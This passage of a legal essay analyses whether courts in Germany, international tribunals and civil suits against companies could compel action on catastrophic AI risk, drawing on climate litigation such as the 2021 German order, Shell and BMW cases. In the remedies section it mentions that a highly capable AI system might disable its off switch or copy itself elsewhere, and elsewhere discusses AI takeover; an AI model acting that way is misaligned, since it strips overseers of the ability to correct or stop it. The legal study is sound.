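A plaintiff with standing must still show that the defendant broke a legal duty and that a judge could order something useful. In Germany, a claim that the government must investigate catastrophic AI risk and plan for it would have a modest chance of success. A claim seeking to halt AI development would be much less likely to succeed in any country, because a judge would have to choose a limit that no legislature has set and that scientists have not agreed on.

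### The German argument applied to AI

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court accepted that weak climate rules now could force harsh restrictions on young people later. A complainant could make the same argument about weak AI rules, but this would extend the ruling well beyond what the judges decided, and nobody seems to have published such an argument. Scholars have mostly considered extending the ruling to other burdens that build up over time. *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung* (Kirchhof 2022), for example, covers social insurance and public debt alongside climate protection.

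The AI version would have five steps:

1. The constitution obliges the state to protect life, so if AI threatened to kill millions of people, the state would have to intervene, however drastic the measures.
2. Under today's rules, developers keep building more capable systems, while hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on them.
3. Beyond some point, people could no longer regain control of these systems.
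4. To avoid reaching that point, a later government would have to act suddenly, for example by shutting down systems that the economy relies on and restricting who may own powerful computers.
5. People who are young now would live under those restrictions, so the state must justify its inaction today.

This argument applies only to restrictions that the state imposes, as in the climate case. If AI systems took control of a country, people would lose their freedom to the machines or to whoever directed them. They could complain that the state had failed to protect them, but the court would apply its lenient test to that claim. The argument therefore covers an emergency shutdown but not an AI takeover. It is also weaker the more suddenly the danger might arrive, because a government that notices the danger too late will never impose the restrictions.

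Geiger, in *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, a seminar paper by a law student at Bayreuth that draws on the scholarly literature, finds three conditions in the 2021 order. An AI complainant would struggle with all of them:

| Condition | Climate in 2021 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have established an irreversible danger to something the constitution protects | Carbon dioxide stays in the air and warms the planet | Experts disagree about whether the danger exists |
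| The law is specific enough to give judges a standard | A temperature limit in a statute and a rough national carbon budget | No limit and nothing to count |
| If the state does too little now, the constitution will compel it to restrict freedom later | The state must stop warming | The duty to protect life might require a shutdown, but no court has said so |

The lack of a legal standard is the biggest problem. In March 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, rejected a climate suit against the carmaker BMW. *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026) explains that present emissions restrict later freedom, in the legal sense, only if the legislature itself must stay within an emissions budget that is at least roughly identifiable. Germany as a whole has such a budget but its transport sector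 does not, so even high emissions from cars do not legally force any particular restriction later. If the argument fails for one sector of a country that has a budget, it is unlikely to succeed for AI, which no budget covers.

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. But this threshold only decides which models have to meet extra duties. It doesn't set a total for companies to share, so any number of them may cross it.

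Geiger accuses the Constitutional Court of inconsistency, which gives a complainant some help. In 2021 the court used a national carbon budget that no treaty prescribes, yet in 2022 it refused to divide that budget among the federal states because no law specified how. A complainant could argue that the judges have already accepted a rough measure with no basis in law and could do so again. The counterargument is that, for carbon, scientists had at least agreed that a global budget existed.

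Scientists have not agreed on anything similar for AI. In *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“*, Hügel reports warnings from scientists that AI development could pass tipping points unnoticed, but nobody can say where those points lie. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial as blind to how people manage risk in general. The precautionary duty in the 2021 order would not make up for the lack of scientific agreement, because the judges took it from Article 20a, which protects only the environment.

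Some scholars reject the underlying idea. Behrendt (2024) argues that basic rights cannot have the time dimension the court described, and that judges must ask whether the state has legal duties to people who will hold rights later.

A complainant might do better to argue that parliament knows too little about the risk. *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026), a note by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains that legislators have wide discretion only if they have first established the relevant facts carefully. They must use the sources available to them when they predict what a law will do, and judges may check the prediction more closely when more important interests are at stake. A court could find that parliament had never properly examined the risk of losing control of AI, without deciding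 how large that risk is. The government would reply that the EU has examined the risk and that these rules apply to laws parliament has passed, not to laws it has left to others.

The 2021 order also suggests a remedy that doesn't require estimating the probability of extinction. Just as parliament had to plan early for emissions after 2030, it could set dates by which hospitals and power grids must be able to run without advanced AI. Fewer people would then suffer if the state later had to shut down the AI systems.

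### Does international law oblige states to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue more broadly in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges every state to regulate AI to guard against human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life, which nearly every state has accepted by treaty. They combine the two partly because no court exists to enforce the precautionary principle on its own, while several tribunals hear human rights complaints.

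Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They concede that scientists disagree on the probability, and they class AI with risks whose very existence experts dispute, but they think precaution can apply even to those risks. The German judges in the collider case wanted a coherent account of the harm before applying precaution. Druzin and colleagues do describe a mechanism, in which a system pursues a badly specified goal and resists attempts to switch it off. But they illustrate it largely with thought experiments, such as a machine that turns all matter into paper clips. A litigant in 2026 could use recorded incidents instead.

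Claimants would next have to show that the precautionary principle is law outside environmental protection. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety, and EU courts that apply the principle to public health. They also note that the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns. Their footnotes contain the main objection. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative ruling by an international court that precaution was a principle of general or customary international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. Later rulings have strengthened the principle, but mainly in disputes over the sea. Extending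 it to AI is a reasonable proposal, but judges who accepted it would be making new law.

Even where the precautionary principle applies, lawyers disagree about whether it requires a state to act or only justifies action the state chooses to take. Druzin and colleagues argue that it requires action. They rely on a 2011 opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a duty of care, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also mention a more radical view, that developers should have to prove their products safe. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

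The weaker reading of precaution could still help a government defend restrictions on AI. If another state challenged them under trade law, the government would not need a scientific majority on its side. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that a state may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. Precaution is therefore easier to use to defend an AI law than to force a state to pass one.

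The state's obligation would have to come from the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state to act only if it knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to particular people. In 1997, people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station lost their case at the court because they had not shown that it put them in specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing cases on dangerous activities, including a rubbish tip in Turkey and a reservoir in Russia, in which the state had a duty to regulate the hazard itself. These cases help less than Druzin and colleagues suggest, because the tip had exploded and the reservoir had flooded people's homes by the time the court ruled, so nobody could deny the danger.

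They also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In a 2019 commentary, the committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies, and it endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage. In a case brought by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could likewise argue that it still had time to act on AI, until it was too late. The committee's findings also do not bind states as a court judgment would, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, does not let individuals complain to it.

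Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so Druzin and colleagues ask states to regulate private developers. They argue that a state is also responsible for threats that cross its borders, citing a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar idea in the Portuguese children's case in 2024. A Brazilian might therefore have a better claim against a neighbouring state than a Portuguese citizen has against Germany. Neither has a claim against the United States in either court, since it has not ratified the American Convention.

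If a tribunal accepted every step, the state would have to adopt rules on licensing, security and supervision, but it could choose most of their content. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what the rules should be. An EU government would cite the AI Act in its defence. Druzin and colleagues consider the Act inadequate because it does not confront extinction, but its preamble mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intentions. A judge might well decide that a state with such a law had met such a vague duty.

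### The cost of a halt to later generations

Critics of precaution argue that restricting AI also harms people. John McGinnis, an American law professor quoted by Druzin and colleagues, argues that AI's large benefits are certain while experts disagree about the danger, and wants to postpone regulation until officials know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that precautionary rules will slow economic growth and social progress. A defendant could also argue that the right to life supports its side, citing a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect life, for example against outbreaks of disease.

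Cass Sunstein, the American scholar on whom many of these critics rely, attacked the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* because it can forbid both action and inaction, since either may be dangerous. But he makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability is unknown. In those cases he accepts a large margin of safety, as long as regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. This exception supports inexpensive safeguards more clearly than a halt.

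The size of the trade-off depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive, an average loss of 80 million lives. A ten-year halt that removed a tenth of that risk would save 8 million lives on average. But if the halt also delayed medicines that would have saved a million people a year, 10 million people would die as a result. If the halt removed a fifth of the risk instead, it would save 16 million lives on average, more than the 10 million lost to the delay.

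Counting future people changes the result, because a temporary halt would do them little harm. Someone born in 2100 would still get medicines that arrived ten years late, but would never be born if humanity went extinct in 2060. The claim that a halt would deprive future people of AI's benefits is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause. A judge could follow this reasoning and still have no evidence for any of the figures.

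### Companies as defendants

A plaintiff who sues an AI developer does not have to prove that a government did too little. European climate plaintiffs have sued an oil company, a power company and carmakers directly. Some judges have accepted that a company can owe a duty, but they have been unwilling to quantify it.

| Case | What the judges accepted | Why the claim failed | Position in December 2026 |
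|---|---|---|---|
| *Milieudefensie v. Shell* | Shell must cut its emissions | No percentage for a single company | Dutch Supreme Court judgment expected in 2027 |
| *Lliuya v. RWE* | A large emitter can be liable for a specific risk to property | The risk to the plaintiff's house was too low | Dismissed in May 2025 |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz | Someone who creates a danger must take reasonable precautions | No emissions budget for a company, and both obeyed the law | Dismissed in March 2026 |

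In 2021, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, won an order from a court in The Hague requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Appeal judges overturned the order in 2024. They agreed that Shell had to reduce its emissions, but they could not determine by how much (Insurance Journal, 2026). Milieudefensie objects that a duty without a target binds nobody. At a Supreme Court hearing on 22 May 2026, it again asked for the 45% cut (Milieudefensie, 2026), which Shell called ineffective and counter-productive (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The Supreme Court can only review how the appeal judges applied the law and explained their findings. Its judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027 (Chambers, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026). Milieudefensie has meanwhile sued Shell again over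 its plans to produce more gas (NL Times, *New lawsuit against Shell*, 2026).

A similar AI case in a sympathetic court would most likely end with the court recognising a general duty of care but setting no specific standard. The judges in *Urgenda* could enforce a figure for emissions cuts because governments had accepted a range for whole countries, while the judges in the Shell case found no such agreement for a single company. No such figure exists for AI, either for countries or for companies, so a developer told to take care not to cause a catastrophe could reply that it already does.

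Shell's other defence came from its chief executive, who said that a court order would not reduce customers' demand for petrol, diesel or gas, so rivals would supply them instead. An AI developer could say the same about a chatbot. The argument is weaker against a plaintiff who fears a particular kind of system, because stopping the company closest to building it would at least delay it.

In *Lliuya v. RWE*, a Peruvian farmer sued the German power company RWE because he feared that a melting glacier would cause a lake to flood his house in the Andes. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of protection that matched its share of historical emissions. On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim after its experts put the risk of a flood reaching his house at about 1% over thirty years. But the court also held that large emitters can in principle be liable for a specific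 threat to property, even outside Germany and before any damage occurs, as Weil's *Climate litigation on the rise* explains. If a plaintiff can prove the causal link, the company may have to pay for prevention.

The Hamm ruling would help a plaintiff on cross-border harm but not on probability. The judges found a 1% chance of harm within thirty years too low, and a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in that time is the same risk for any one person or house. A plaintiff would answer that the harm would be far worse than a flooded house, and that the Constitutional Court has said more serious harm needs less probability. But the Constitutional Court was discussing the state's duties, and civil judges need not apply the same scale to a private company.

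The carmaker suits came closest to the 2021 ruling. Three directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked the courts to stop BMW from selling new combustion cars anywhere in the world after October 2030, unless the cars caused no net rise in greenhouse gases, and to cap emissions from cars sold before then at 604 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. They argued that by using up Germany's carbon budget, BMW would force parliament to restrict their lives later. The Bundesgerichtshof thought the law might well protect their personal freedom here, but it found that individual companies had no carbon budget and held that BMW would not be responsible for what parliament did. It also rejected the case against Mercedes-Benz that day, for the same reasons.

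Part of the judgment would help a plaintiff suing over AI risk. The judges repeated the general rule of German civil law that anyone who creates any kind of danger must take the precautions a sensible person would think necessary. These can include precautions against crimes by others, which matters if the plaintiff fears that a terrorist will use an AI model to build a weapon. Obeying official rules does not always satisfy this duty. But if legislators have written a rule to prevent that particular danger, and nothing about the case is unusual, judges will not demand more than the rule does. The EU's limits on car emissions, which cite the Paris climate targets, were such a rule.

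A plaintiff suing over AI risk would have to argue that no existing rule deals with loss of control. The European rules on the most capable models weaken that argument against developers who follow them. The argument would be stronger against a company that had ignored its own safety tests, because the facts would be unusual and a judge would not need to overrule the legislature.

Verfassungsblog (2026) described the carmaker rulings as remarkably restrained and the claim behind them as hard to copy in other legal systems. ECCHR, a human rights group in Berlin, maintains in its *Q&A zur Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum vorzeitigen „Verbrenner-Aus“* that the rulings do not affect other pending climate suits. That is plausible for suits like Lliuya's, which concern physical damage rather than future laws. Greenpeace brought separate claims against Volkswagen, according to EVMagz.

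### What could a judge order?

The four possible remedies differ in who would have to obey them and in how much a judge would have to know:

| Remedy | Who must obey | What the judge must know | Would development move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the state has broken its duty | The government, with no penalty attached | That a duty exists and the state has neglected it | No |
| Order to legislate | Parliament | That present law ignores a serious risk | Only if the new law is strict |
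| Required safeguards | Developers and the agency that checks them | Which safeguards work, and on which models | Some of it might |
| Halt | Developers | That nothing less is enough, what to stop and when to let it resume | Probably, unless other countries also stop it |

A declaration that the government has broken the law requires less of the judge and the government than any other remedy. The judges in *Juliana* thought it would not reduce the plaintiffs' injuries. It could still matter in a country whose government usually accepts court rulings, because ministers would have to explain to voters why they had not ended the breach.

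Court orders to legislate have produced results in climate cases. Germany and South Korea both amended their laws, but their parliaments could fill the gaps in those laws with emissions figures. A parliament ordered to legislate on AI could comply by requiring companies to write safety reports, and a judge would have no standard for finding that law inadequate. International treaties offer little more guidance. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues cite, requires states to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but only uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A court could order a government to make that assessment but could not dictate its conclusion.

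An order requiring safeguards would affect AI developers. The safeguards might resemble those in the bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to have a way to shut down a very large model completely before training it. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. A judge could order similar steps if experts testified that they were feasible and that careful companies already took them. But Druzin and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might disable its off switch or copy itself elsewhere, so an order to install an off switch might work only on systems that are not yet dangerous.

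A country can apply safeguards to every product sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with cars. This would discourage companies from moving away to avoid the rules. It would not cover a dangerous system that a company trains abroad and never sells, and a system could escape its developer's control before it reached the market.

A halt would need the most precise wording and the most evidence. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected some of the directors' alternative requests because they were too vague to enforce. These would have required BMW to avoid anything that stood in the way of climate neutrality from 2045, and the court said that BMW could not be sure of complying even if it stopped selling combustion cars at once. An order not to develop AI that could escape human control would be too vague for the same reason, because developers do not know in advance which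 systems could do so. An order not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing power would be clear enough, but the judge would have to justify the amount, and more efficient training methods could soon make the limit meaningless.

The companies that campaigners are suing in California would probably obey a final court order, since a judge could fine them and their executives for disobeying, but their foreign competitors would not have to obey it. Druzin and colleagues describe an intensifying race with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and note that AI is software that anyone with enough computing power can run. As they argue, this is a good reason for every state to regulate AI, but it also gives a judge in one state reason to doubt that a halt would make anyone safer.

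A company does not necessarily escape a lawsuit by leaving the country. Shell moved its headquarters from the Netherlands to London in 2022, and the Dutch courts kept hearing the case against it. But an AI developer could move new training to a data centre abroad much faster than an oil company can move a refinery, and a judge would find it harder to check what was happening there.

A judge can also order governments to cooperate if the worry is that development will move to another country. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant near the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but it required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out together how to deal with them, citing "prudence and caution".
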